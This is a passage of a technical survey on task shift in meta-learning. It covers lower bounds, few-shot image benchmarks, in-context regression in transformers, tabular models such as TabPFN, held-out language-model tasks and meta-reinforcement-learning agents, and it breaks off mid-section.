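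Suppose there are $J$ possible tasks, and any two have parameters at least $2\delta$ apart, but similar data. Similar here means that the divergence between any two is at most $\alpha$ bits per example. The learner has trained on $m$ of them and receives $k$ examples from one it has never seen. Its worst-case expected loss is at least

$$\psi(\delta)\; \frac{\log_2(J - m) - k\alpha - 1}{\log_2 J},$$

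where $\psi(\delta)$ is the loss for a parameter error of size $\delta$. To do well, the learner has to work out which of the $J - m$ unseen tasks it faces, which takes $\log_2(J-m)$ bits, and each example supplies at most $\alpha$ of them.

With 1,024 tasks, five examples from the new task and $\alpha = 0.5$, the lower bound on error is $0.65\,\psi(\delta)$ for a learner with no training tasks and $0.55\,\psi(\delta)$ for one that has trained on half of the tasks. It stays above zero until the learner has trained on 1,013 tasks. The number of examples per training task doesn't appear in the bound, so unlimited data on the same training tasks would not remove this error. More examples from the new task would remove it, and with 16 the bound no longer rules out a perfect learner.

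The bound concerns the hardest case, so it doesn't show that a given learner must get worse under a given shift. It also requires many tasks that look alike but have clearly different solutions. Lucas and colleagues note that their weak notion of how tasks are related may make the bound too pessimistic.

### What few-shot image benchmarks measure

Researchers have measured performance under task shift for years, often without intending to. Setlur and colleagues argue that a benchmark with separate training and test classes has different training and test task distributions by construction. Suppose 1,000 five-class training tasks came from one pool of 100 classes. The chance that they missed any particular class would be $0.95^{1000}$, or practically zero, so no classes would be left for a separate test set. If the pool had 100,000 classes, the tasks would cover about 4,900 of them. miniImageNet's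 training tasks cover exactly 64 classes, which is not what either pool would produce.

This matters because the methods that do best without a shift are not the same ones that do best with it. Setlur and colleagues compared four methods: prototypical networks, two that fit a simple classifier (ridge regression or a support vector machine) on top of learned features, and a version of MAML without second derivatives. The table shows their accuracy in percent with five examples per class, on shoe tasks with two classes and miniImageNet tasks with five classes.

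| Method | Shoes, same distribution | Shoes, new attributes | miniImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 86.58 | 74.67 | 76.22 |
| Ridge regression | 85.56 | 73.50 | 77.20 |
| Support vector machine | 85.12 | 72.84 | 77.72 |
| MAML without second derivatives | 80.14 | 68.12 | 75.96 |

The top three methods rank in opposite orders on miniImageNet and the shoe dataset. Task shift alone can't explain this, because new attributes lowered every method's score on the shoe dataset by about 12 points without changing the order. The ranking of methods can therefore differ between two shifted benchmarks, depending on the kind of shift.

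In a better-controlled comparison, the team kept the dataset fixed and tested the same trained learners on both new images of the training classes and images of new classes, using four standard benchmarks. The learners often ranked differently on the two tests. On the training classes, the four methods ranked as they had on the unshifted shoe tasks. Two methods that begin by training an ordinary classifier beat all the meta-learners on new classes, but not on the training classes.

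Some training choices also raised accuracy on new classes but lowered it on the training classes. One was always using the same support images for each training class. Another was training prototypical networks on tasks with more classes than the test tasks had.

Shift also makes it harder to choose which version of a learner to keep. Researchers usually save copies during training and keep the one that does best on a set of validation classes, but those classes also differ from the test classes. On FC-100, the copy chosen this way scored 0.7 to 1.2 points below the best saved copy, while the methods often differed from each other by less than 1.5 points. In one run on miniImageNet, the later copies' rankings on validation and test classes were slightly negatively correlated.

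The choice of test classes adds further uncertainty, since miniImageNet has only 20. Setlur and colleagues took two learners whose accuracy differed by 0.5 points over 120 unused classes and compared them on 100 random sets of 20. The worse learner scored higher in 15% of the sets, and in 25% the better learner's lead was more than twice its true size. With a pool of 552 classes, the worse learner scored higher in 20% of the sets when the true difference was 0.5 points and in 10% when it was 1 point. When they tested on 160 classes instead of 20, the worse learner never scored higher.

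## Task shift in models that learn from examples in their context

Bounds on task shift apply to every learner of a given type, and most are too loose to predict what a particular learner will do. Small transformers that learn regression from examples in their input can be studied more closely, because researchers choose both the meta-training and test task distributions and can often calculate what an ideal learner would predict. In most of these experiments, a task is a weight vector $w$. The transformer reads pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = w^\top x_i$ plus noise, and predicts $y$ for a new $x$. Researchers in this area call meta-training *pretraining*.

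### How many tasks it takes to learn a general rule

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, varied the number of different weight vectors in pretraining. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe the two outcomes as Bayesian prediction with two different priors. With few tasks, the transformer behaves as if the training vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$ were the only ones that exist. For noise variance $\sigma^2$, such a predictor estimates

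$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-S_j/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad S_j = \sum_i (y_i - w_j^\top x_i)^2.$$

A model trained on many tasks behaves as if its prior were the whole distribution from which the training vectors were drawn. If that distribution is Gaussian, the resulting rule is ridge regression.

Suppose the training tasks are lines with slopes −1, 0.5 and 2, and a new task has slope 1. As examples accumulate, the first predictor settles on 0.5, while ridge regression approaches 1. Unlike a learner with the memorization problem described earlier, the first predictor does use its support set, but only to choose among the training tasks.

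Azizian and Hasan report that the best performance took thousands of training tasks when the context held 16 or 64 examples, though the number varied a lot between settings and rose with the number of weights. They drew the new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so this threshold is the number of tasks needed to represent that distribution well enough. It doesn't show what happens under task shift.

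### Training on part of the task space

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied both which tasks they pretrained the transformer on and how many. Their weight vectors have ten entries and length 1, so they lie on a sphere. Pretraining used only a cap of that sphere, the vectors within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction $v$. At $\phi = 180°$ the cap is the whole sphere. The researchers trained twelve transformers on contexts of 50 examples, with $\phi$ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each one on narrow bands of the sphere at every angle from $v$.

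Without noise, transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, the error was low and nearly equal at every angle. This included test tasks at 175°, almost directly opposite the centre of the cap, which had zero probability in pretraining.

An exact Bayesian learner could not have done this. With many slightly noisy examples, its estimate settles on the vector in the cap that fits best. For a 120° cap and a task at 175°, that vector is 55° away from the right one, which gives a mean squared error of $2 - 2\cos 55° \approx 0.85$, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers generalized because they failed to fit the Bayesian solution.

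This failure probably occurs because a wide cap gives a learner little to exploit. A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions. After ten noise-free examples, least squares and the Bayesian estimate also agree on every training task, so a learner gains little in training by specializing. Noise makes prior knowledge more valuable, and with a noise variance of 0.25 the transition moved to about 135°. But coverage cannot be the full explanation, because in three dimensions a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere and the transition was still near 120°. No theory yet predicts the transition angle.

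Specializing helped with short contexts, where transformers trained on narrow caps beat least squares on tasks from their own cap. With long contexts, the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on tasks from that cap. Transformers trained on wide caps performed about like least squares, except that their error did not fall exactly to zero after ten examples.

To compare the width of the cap with the number of tasks, the team trained another 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks. They found three outcomes:

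- With few tasks, the transformer fitted the training tasks and failed on new ones, even from the same cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, it generalized within the cap but not beyond it.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, it generalized to the whole sphere.

A large number of training tasks therefore could not make up for a narrow range of them. More depth didn't help either, since transformers with two, three and ten layers all had the transition near 120°. A classification version had its transition at about 135°. When the task was a small nonlinear network with 12 parameters, the transition came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the parameters. The angle evidently depends on the kind of task, and it is hard to say what "120°" would mean outside such geometric settings.

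### Which directions the training tasks cover

Two task distributions can allow the same weight vectors but put most of their variation in different directions. In one, the first input might matter a lot in most tasks and the second hardly at all, and in the other the reverse. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated the error for this kind of shift in a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer. The pretraining batch has $k$ distinct tasks from a Gaussian with covariance $C_{\text{train}}$, and the test tasks come from a Gaussian with covariance $C_{\text{test}}$. When the number of inputs $d$ is large, the error is approximately

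$$e_{\text{scalar}} + \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\, K\big).$$

The quantity $e_{\text{scalar}}$ depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The matrix $K$ depends on the pretraining tasks and is large in the directions where they varied little. It is built from the regularized inverse

$$F \approx (R_k + \sigma I)^{-1}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\rho + c_{\text{train}}}{\alpha} + \tilde\lambda,$$

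where $R_k$ is the covariance of the $k$ tasks that pretraining actually used, $\rho$ is the noise variance, $c_{\text{train}}$ is the average variance of the weights and $\alpha$ is the number of examples per input dimension. The extra term $\tilde\lambda$ is zero once there are more than $d^2$ pretraining sequences. Short contexts and noisy labels make $\sigma$ larger, and the model then resolves the weaker directions less well.

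A cruder measure, $\frac{1}{d}\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}} C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$, shows the pattern. Suppose there are two inputs and the weights have variances 1.8 and 0.2 in pretraining. The measure is 1 if the test tasks have the same variances and 4.56 if the variances are swapped. It is 0.56 if the test tasks have variance 2 in the first direction and none in the second. Tests confined to the strongest training direction are therefore easier than tests on the training distribution. Letey and colleagues prove that this holds for the full formula when $\tilde\lambda = 0$ and the total variance is fixed. Similarly, in the example on the line, the common start did best when only the favoured mode remained.

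Pretraining on tasks from the test distribution does not always give the lowest test error. Letey and colleagues let the variance of the tasks in direction $i$ be proportional to $i^{-p}$, where a larger $p$ concentrates the variation in fewer directions. The test tasks had $p = 0.9$. When pretraining had few distinct tasks, a somewhat larger $p$ in pretraining gave a lower error than 0.9 did. A small sample of tasks gives little information about the many weak directions, so the model gains more by learning the strong ones well. If $p$ is too large, pretraining misses directions that the test tasks use, and the error rises again. The advantage also fades once pretraining has enough distinct tasks to cover the weak directions.

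The formula also shows that more tasks are not always better. Each additional distinct task lowered the error when the distributions were well aligned, but the error could rise steadily with more tasks when they were badly aligned, presumably because the model learned the wrong emphasis more precisely.

Letey and colleagues tested their measure on a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, which their theory does not cover. Across many test distributions, the rank correlation between the measure and the transformer's error was 0.99. The crude measure above reached 0.96, so the exact theory adds little if the aim is only to rank test distributions. Centered kernel alignment, a standard similarity score, reached only 0.39. Like the crude measure, it does not account for the limited numbers of tasks and examples, and it was designed to compare nonlinear representations.

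### How often pretraining includes extreme tasks

The shape of a pretraining distribution matters far from its centre, even when every task has some probability. Azizian and Hasan analyse an ideal Bayesian predictor that receives $T$ observations from a true task $\theta^*$. Its expected error in identifying the task, which they measure as a divergence between the data that the inferred and true tasks produce, is at most

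$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

plus a term of order $(\log T)/T$ that hardly depends on the prior. Here $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the density of the true task in pretraining, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, selects the version of the divergence. The rarer the task, the more examples the predictor needs.

The table shows $\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))$ under two priors for a task that consists of a single slope. One prior is a standard Gaussian. The other is a Student-*t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance. Its tails are heavier, meaning that extreme slopes are more common.

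| True slope | Gaussian prior | Student-t prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The Gaussian prior is slightly better than the Student-t prior for ordinary slopes and much worse for extreme ones. Suppose four examples at $x = 1$, with noise variance 1, have an average height of 10. The Gaussian prior gives an estimated slope of $10 \cdot 4/5 = 8$, because it gives almost no probability to slopes near 10 and so pulls the estimate toward zero. The Student-t prior gives an estimate of about 9.9.

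Heavy tails also have a drawback. Pretraining uses a finite sample of tasks, and a few extreme tasks can dominate it, so that a different sample would have given a different model. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between the training loss and the loss on new tasks from the same distribution. When the probability $\delta$ that the bound fails is very small, the bound grows like $\delta^{-1/q}$, where $q$ is the number of moments of the prior that they can use. For $\delta = 0.001$, this factor is about 32 for a Student-t prior with 3 degrees of freedom and about 2.2 with 10. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pretraining tasks.

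They tested this trade-off on transformers pretrained for linear regression with 64 examples. The pretraining priors were Student-t distributions with 3, 5 and 10 degrees of freedom and a Gaussian, all with the same variance. They drew the test tasks from a Gaussian whose mean they shifted away from zero by varying distances. With unlimited pretraining tasks, lighter-tailed priors gave the lowest error for small shifts and heavier-tailed priors for large ones. With few pretraining tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage.

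The results were similar when the transformer had to predict a randomly fluctuating quantity that drifts back toward an average. For this task they also used generalized normal priors, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|\theta/a|^{\beta}}$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives heavier tails. Values of $\beta$ from 1 to 2.5 gave the same ordering. In each case they reported the lowest error across context lengths, which makes all the models look better, though they say the error averaged over context lengths behaved similarly.

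Models also need more pretraining tasks when the observations in a sequence depend strongly on earlier ones. In a test with long-range dependence and no task shift, cutting the number of pretraining tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error. With weaker dependence, the error barely changed.

### A guarantee for mixtures of difficulty levels

The pretraining distributions discussed so far each had one centre. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study a mixture $\pi = \sum_\alpha \lambda_\alpha \pi_\alpha$. Each task is an unknown function of $d$ inputs, and $\alpha$ measures its smoothness. Smoother functions are easier to learn from few examples, so the modes differ in difficulty. The test tasks come from a distribution $\mu$ in which every function has the same smoothness $\beta$, and the transformer is not told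 $\beta$.

They measure the shift with the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\mu, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(\frac{\mu}{\pi}\Big)^2\Big] - 1,$$

which is infinite if $\mu$ includes tasks that $\pi$ never produces. Let $g_\pi$ be the ideal Bayesian predictor for the pretraining mixture, $g$ the true function and $B$ a limit on the size of the functions. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the transformer's *shortfall*, the amount by which its average error on pretraining tasks exceeds that of $g_\pi$. Then the transformer's excess error on the test tasks is at most

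$$4B\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi) + 1\big)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(g_\pi - g)^2\big].$$

The shift multiplies only the shortfall, which a larger transformer and more pretraining tasks can make as small as desired. The remaining error belongs to the Bayesian predictor. Ma, Wang and Samworth prove that, with $n$ examples, it is at most a constant times

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

for every function of smoothness $\beta$ in the mixture. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate, even one that knows $\mu$. For functions that depend on only $r$ combinations of the inputs, $r$ replaces $d$. With five inputs and $\beta = 2$, halving the error takes about 4.8 times as many examples. If the function depends on only one combination of them, it takes about 2.4 times as many.

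The transformer is robust in the sense that the constant is the same for all test distributions whose divergence from the mode is at most a chosen limit $\kappa$. However, the transformer's size and the number of pretraining tasks have to increase with $\kappa$, and the theorem doesn't give the rate. The increase could be large. Suppose pretraining draws each coefficient of a function uniformly between −1 and 1, and the test draws them uniformly between 0 and 1. Each coefficient then doubles $\chi^2 + 1$, so with ten coefficients the shortfall has to be 1,024 times smaller to keep the same bound. If the mode makes up only 1% of pretraining, the shortfall may have to be another 100 times smaller.

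In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, a transformer pretrained on about 115 million sequences received 30 examples of functions of five inputs that depended on one combination of those inputs. Its error was nearly the same with and without this change in coefficients, at all four smoothness levels. They still expect fine-tuning to help when the transformer is too small, there is too little pretraining data, the shift is severe, or the test tasks fall outside the support of the pretraining distribution.

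### Why some results look optimistic and others pessimistic

Goddard and colleagues also discuss two studies in which transformers performed poorly. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested them on weight vectors at right angles to those in pretraining, and Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) changed the distribution of the inputs. The table lists the shifts in weights or functions, including the sums of lines and sinusoids on which Yadlowsky and colleagues found erratic predictions.

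| Study | Test tasks | Possible in pretraining? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | New tasks, same distribution | Yes | Good with enough distinct tasks |
| Ma and colleagues | One difficulty level, with changed proportions of tasks | Yes | Best possible rate, if the transformer is large enough |
| Letey and colleagues | Variation moved to other directions | Yes, if pretraining varied in all directions | Error rises or falls with alignment |
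| Azizian and Hasan | Centre moved away from zero | Yes, but possibly very rare | Error grows with the move, less so with heavy tails |
| Goddard and colleagues | Weight vectors outside the cap | No | Good if the cap was wide |
| Hill and colleagues | Weight vectors at right angles to pretraining | No | Poor |
| Yadlowsky and colleagues | Sums of a line and a sinusoid | No | Erratic |

When the test tasks have nonzero probability in pretraining, the theory of Bayesian prediction applies, and the learner can recover from the shift given enough examples and enough pretraining. Azizian and Hasan's more detailed theorem also covers tasks with zero density in pretraining. For those tasks, the bound no longer goes to zero as examples accumulate, which agrees with the Bayesian calculation for the cap.

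Outside the support, the Bayesian theory can describe what an ideal learner would do, but a real transformer may have learned another rule that fits the pretraining tasks about equally well, so the outcome depends on which rule it learned. If no pretraining task uses the third input, for example, the transformer can ignore that input without doing worse in pretraining, but it will then fail on a task that depends on it. This may explain the failure at right angles. Although every direction mattered in at least some tasks in the cap experiments, the transformer came close to ignoring some directions when the caps were narrow. Early in training on a 45° cap, it used only the part of each input that pointed along $v$.

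Tasks on the opposite side of the sphere may also be less different from the training tasks than they appear. Reversing the sign of $w$ reverses the sign of every noise-free label, which reverses the prediction of any rule that is linear in the labels, such as least squares. Such a rule has the same error at $-v$ as at $v$, so success at 175° is good evidence that the transformer learned a rule of this kind, but weaker evidence that transformers can handle new kinds of function.

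Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's result is compatible with this account. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the pretraining inputs behind that result were not varied enough, and they found a noisy version of the same transition when they varied the inputs.

### Tabular models trained on synthetic tasks

Models for tabular data are a practical case in which nearly every real task involves a shift. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a transformer that takes the labelled rows of a table as input and predicts the labels of further rows without gradient steps. It was pretrained only on artificial tables, about 130 million according to *TabClustPFN* (2026), each generated from a random network of cause and effect. Many later models use the same approach.

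In the Bayesian account, the generator of artificial tables is the prior. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a network trained on these tables works on a real table to the extent that the real table resembles those from the prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) calls a systematic difference between real tables and the prior *prior misspecification*, and warns that it can reduce both accuracy and calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Nobody knows the distribution that real tables come from, so nobody can calculate its chi-squared divergence from the prior or check whether the prior includes a given table.

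The best evidence on how much the prior matters comes from Bouadi and colleagues, whose generator of varied tables appeared earlier. They trained the same small transformer on 40,000 artificial tables from each of several generators and tested it on 52 real classification datasets, 21 from the TabArena benchmark and 31 from OpenML-CC18. The table shows the average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing. TabICL, another tabular transformer, uses generators that add decision trees to TabPFN's networks.

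| Source of the artificial tables | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, first version | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL, first version | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICL, second version | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Five kinds of mechanism, one per table | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Several kinds combined in each table | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| One per table, plus strong realistic flaws | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| One per table, plus support–query differences | 0.801 | 0.781 |
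| Everything together, from mild to hard | 0.819 | 0.825 |

The rows differ only in their training tasks, so the change in prior explains why the same network went from nearly guessing to making useful predictions. Combining several mechanisms within one table helped most. Real tables may well contain such mixtures, with some columns related smoothly and others by thresholds.

The size of these gaps doesn't carry over to full-scale models. TabPFN trained on more than 3,000 times as many tables as the 40,000 used here, and a score of 0.519 suggests that the network had barely begun to learn from the first generator. The experiment mostly compares how quickly a small network learns from each prior.

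The gains were also not additive. Adding realistic flaws to the mixture of single and combined mechanisms lowered the OpenML-CC18 score from 0.831 to 0.801. Bouadi and colleagues attribute this to a training budget too small for so much variety. Azizian and Hasan found a similar effect with heavy tails, where a broader prior needs more pretraining tasks.

Training on tables whose support and query rows differ gave a smaller gain. In some of these tables, one column predicts the label well in the support rows, but in the query rows it is uninformative or its relationship to the label reverses. This should teach the network not to rely on shortcuts. The benchmarks contain few such shifts, so they could not show much benefit from this training.

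It is harder to show that realistic tables are the reason better priors work. Bouadi and colleagues compared artificial tables from their full generator and from TabICL's second version with four real datasets. Theirs matched the real correlations between columns better, scoring 0.795 against 0.760 on an electricity dataset, but TabICL's matched the distribution of values within single columns better. The combined scores differed by only 0.006 to 0.014. Scores this close cannot explain much of the difference in accuracy, and they do not measure how the label depends on the columns, which matters most for prediction.

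The most direct way to reduce the shift is to train on real tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites two such results. TabDPT, pretrained on a large collection of real tables, was competitive with models trained on artificial ones. Real-TabPFN improved on the second version of TabPFN by continuing its training on real tables, which suggests that the artificial prior had not fully prepared the model for real data. Drift-Resilient TabPFN instead trains on artificial tables whose generating mechanisms change gradually over time.

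### Language models on held-out tasks

Large language models also learn from examples in their input, but their pretraining distribution is too complicated to write down, so researchers can only hold tasks out of additional training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* with BIG-Bench, a large collection of text tasks such as tracking objects, sorting words and spotting fallacies. They trained the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B on some of the tasks, then tested it on new questions from those tasks and on questions from the held-out tasks. Each question came with three solved examples.

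The CoDI method separates finding a rule from using it. One copy of the model reads the examples, without the question, and writes a general rule and a procedure. A second copy, whose parameters stay fixed, applies the procedure to the question. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when its rules lead to correct and confident answers. Hiding the question is meant to stop the model from copying the answer of the most similar example. The experiments compare CoDI with MetaICL, an earlier method that trains a model directly on many tasks with examples in the input.

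| Qwen3-4B | New questions, trained tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 29.33% | 53.33% |
| MetaICL | 32.00% | 28.67% |
| CoDI | 64.67% | 63.00% |

CoDI gained 35 percentage points on the tasks it had trained on and about 10 on the held-out ones, so most of the benefit did not transfer. The held-out tasks were easier to begin with, so the two final scores are closer than the gains. MetaICL lost almost half its accuracy on held-out tasks. It also fell from 63.13% to 16.80% on a set of mathematics problems, so the training may have damaged the model generally, which would make it a weak baseline for methods that train across tasks.

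CoDI's lead over ordinary prompting was about 12 points with one example and narrowed with more examples. This agrees with the regression experiments, where what a model learned in training matters most when the context is short. CoDI raised held-out accuracy by 4 and 11 points with two other small models. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model without this training, scored 84.00% on the same tasks, so a small model's skill at forming rules did not make up for the difference in scale.

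Most of these scores are for held-out *subtasks*, which can have close relatives among the training tasks. Wang and colleagues also defined harder splits that hold out whole tasks or whole categories, but for these they measured only how predictable the model's accuracy was before additional training. They trained a small network to predict accuracy on held-out tasks from accuracy on the training tasks. It explained 91% of the variation for new questions from the same subtasks, 68% for held-out subtasks, 38% for held-out tasks and 15% for the seven held-out categories. The average prediction error rose from 3.1 to 12.8 percentage points. Good results on familiar tasks are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a new category. Qwen3-4B's pretraining may have included text like any of these tasks, so a held-out category is not necessarily new to the model.

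## Task shift in meta-reinforcement learning

In meta-reinforcement learning, each task is an environment with its own rewards or *dynamics* (how actions change the situation). A curve-fitting learner is given its support set regardless of what it expects, but the agent here builds its own from its first few episodes. What it sees depends on where it goes, which depends on the tasks it has learned to expect. If those expectations are wrong, the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct them.

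### Searching the wrong half of a circle

Suppose an agent starts each 60-step episode at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and moves 0.1 per step. It gets a reward only when it reaches a goal somewhere on the circle. In meta-training, the goals are uniformly distributed over the upper half of the circle.

The best search is to walk 10 steps to one end of the upper half and then follow the arc. The whole arc takes 31 steps, and on average the agent finds the goal halfway along it, at about step 26. In the next episode it can walk straight to the goal.

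Now put the goal at the bottom of the circle. An agent that has learned this search would behave as follows:

1. It walks to the right end and follows the arc over the top to the left end. By step 41 it has received no reward.
2. It has now ruled out every goal that meta-training contained. Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, as it did for sums of a line and a sinusoid, and gives no further guidance.
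3. In training the agent always had a reward by this point, so nothing in training determined its next move. If it happened to continue around the circle, it would reach the goal 16 steps later. It might equally well turn back or stand still.
4. In the second episode it starts again from the centre with a record of 60 steps and possibly no reward. If it repeats its search, it gathers the same evidence again.

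Gradient steps don't help either when all rewards are zero. A basic policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each action's log probability by the reward that followed, so the policy gradient is zero too, and the adapted policy is the same as the initial one.

More informative rewards can mislead the agent in a different way. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, and the goal is at $(0.6, -0.8)$. After one step to the right, the agent is 0.94 from the goal, but it would be equally far from a goal at $(0.6, 0.8)$. In meta-training, only the upper of two such points could be the goal, so the reward after this step was enough to identify it. The agent therefore heads for the upper point, where its reward is −1.6 instead of the 0 it would get at the goal. The rewards fall on the way, which is evidence that it chose the wrong point, but whether it turns around depends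 on whether it learned a general rule, such as moving where rewards rise, or only a lookup from early rewards to goals.

Training on the whole circle would prevent both failures, but the average search would take 41 steps instead of 26. Any broader training, including training for the worst case, similarly worsens performance on ordinary tasks.

### Task vectors outside their training range

Many agents separate identifying the task from acting on it. An encoder turns the agent's experience into a *task vector* $z$, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ chooses an action $a$ from the current state $s$ and $z$. PEARL first draws $z$ from a standard Gaussian and acts on it. It then encodes the resulting experience and draws a better-informed $z$ for the next episode. VariBAD updates its estimate after every step and gives the policy a whole distribution over $z$. It also trains a decoder to predict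 rewards and next states from $z$, so that $z$ has to describe the task.

In meta-training, the encoder learns only from experience on the training tasks, and the policy learns only from the vectors the encoder produces from that experience. A task outside the support of the training distribution can produce experience unlike any seen in training, such as a full sweep without a reward. The encoder still outputs a vector, which may match that of a familiar task, in which case the policy competently carries out the wrong task. The vector may also be unlike any the policy trained on, and then the policy's actions are arbitrary.

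Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) plotted such vectors for the ant robot in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*. The training goals lay in all directions, at distances of 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3 from the start, and the test goals lay at a distance of 1.75. A useful vector for a test goal would sit between those of the near and far goals in the same direction. PEARL's vectors barely separated even the training tasks. VariBAD and two other methods separated the training tasks but scattered the test tasks or placed them without regard to direction. The two-dimensional plots illustrate the problem but don't measure it, because they were made with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

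A task vector can obscure the structure of the tasks even without task shift. PEARL's training penalizes task vectors for departing from a single Gaussian, and Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that this pushes separate modes together and blurs their boundaries. They also describe a circular dependence early in training, when the encoder needs informative experience and the policy needs a good task vector to collect it. The same problem can recur at meta-test if the task is outside the support of the training distribution.

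Their remedy replaces the Gaussian with a mixture whose number of components can grow, based on the Dirichlet process that Jerfel and colleagues used for starting points. The agent learns to identify tasks with a simplified body that has little more than a position and a velocity. Separate controllers then carry out its commands on four more complicated robots. At the last step, the error in following the target was 95% to 99.8% lower than with four earlier methods. Training took 38 million interactions, compared with 160 million for the strongest of those methods. These results mostly show that task knowledge can move between robot bodies.

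### Recurrent and gradient-based agents

A recurrent agent such as RL² records what it has learned about the task in its hidden state, which carries over from one episode to the next, so it needs no explicit task vector. Its weights stay fixed at meta-test. MAML instead collects a few episodes with its initial policy and updates the weights by policy gradient. In principle, MAML should cope better with new kinds of task, because with enough episodes gradient steps can learn whatever ordinary reinforcement learning can, while the recurrent agent can only respond in ways its fixed weights allow. With few episodes, the gradient is noisy and MAML may not do better.

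Hoppmann and Scholz report the opposite ranking in their survey. On a simulated running task with shifted target speeds, RL² earned a reward of around −150 almost from the start, while MAML did no better than −400. These numbers come from Melo (2022), *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, which introduced a transformer agent called TrMRL. In the experiment, a two-legged "cheetah" had to run at a hidden target speed. Training speeds were spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the 20 test tasks had speeds between 3 and 4.

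The reward depends on the gap between the current speed and the target, so, as Melo notes, a single reward fits two targets. The same ambiguity arises on the circle. If an agent runs at 2.5 and the target is 3.5, the gap is 1, which also fits a target of 1.5. Only 1.5 was possible in training, so the learned response would be to slow down.

Melo's paper shows the shifted returns only as curves, averaged over three training runs. The survey's numbers are therefore readings from that plot, and elsewhere the survey gives different readings of it, −500 for MAML and about −100 for agents with memory. The ranking is the same in both sets of readings, but the gap is 250 in the first and 400 in the second.

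Without a shift, the survey reports about −150 for MAML and −25 for the agents with memory, including RL², so MAML was already behind before the speeds changed. MAML lost 250 to 350 points under the shift, and RL² lost 75 to 125. Proportionally, however, RL²'s shortfall grew more, by a factor of four to six compared with about three for MAML. Elsewhere the survey describes RL²'s final performance on these benchmarks as very poor, which makes the −25 doubtful. The experiment also did not include an agent trained on speeds from 3 to 4, so part of every drop may reflect that running faster is harder.

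Melo emphasized other agents. TrMRL beat every baseline on the shifted speeds. PEARL, which had needed the least experience to learn the running tasks, did poorly, and VariBAD's returns were unstable from episode to episode. Melo blames the task vectors that PEARL and VariBAD use, which is a reasonable guess, but the returns alone cannot confirm it.

Kim and colleagues make a second comparison using a robot arm that has to reach a point or push an object to it. In the unshifted version, training and test goals come from the same region. In the "inside" version, the test goals lie in an inner part of the region that is left out of training. In the "outside" version, the training goals come from the inner part and the test goals from the rest. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. Amago is a transformer-based agent, and TAVT is Kim and colleagues' own method.

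| Task | MAML | RL² | VariBAD | Amago | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, no shift | 97 | 95 | 73 | 71 | 98 |
| Reach, inside | 56 | 86 | 82 | 93 | 96 |
| Reach, outside | 48 | 73 | 82 | 43 | 99 |
| Push, no shift | 94 | 98 | 88 | 87 | 98 |
| Push, inside | 78 | 79 | 83 | 98 | 98 |
| Push, outside | 55 | 38 | 65 | 83 | 92 |

RL² held up much better than MAML on both shifted reaching tasks, but the two performed equally well on pushing inside, and MAML did better on pushing outside. Most of these scores vary by 11 to 15 points between runs. It is therefore hard to argue that recurrent agents are generally more robust, especially since *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that RL²'s performance varied more than that of other methods, even on variations of familiar tasks.

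VariBAD reached 82% of the shifted points and 73% of the unshifted ones, a difference within the variation between runs.

### Training on virtual tasks

TAVT tries to make the task vectors meaningful between and beyond the training tasks, and then trains the policy on tasks that exist only as vectors. It first defines a distance between two tasks $i$ and $j$:

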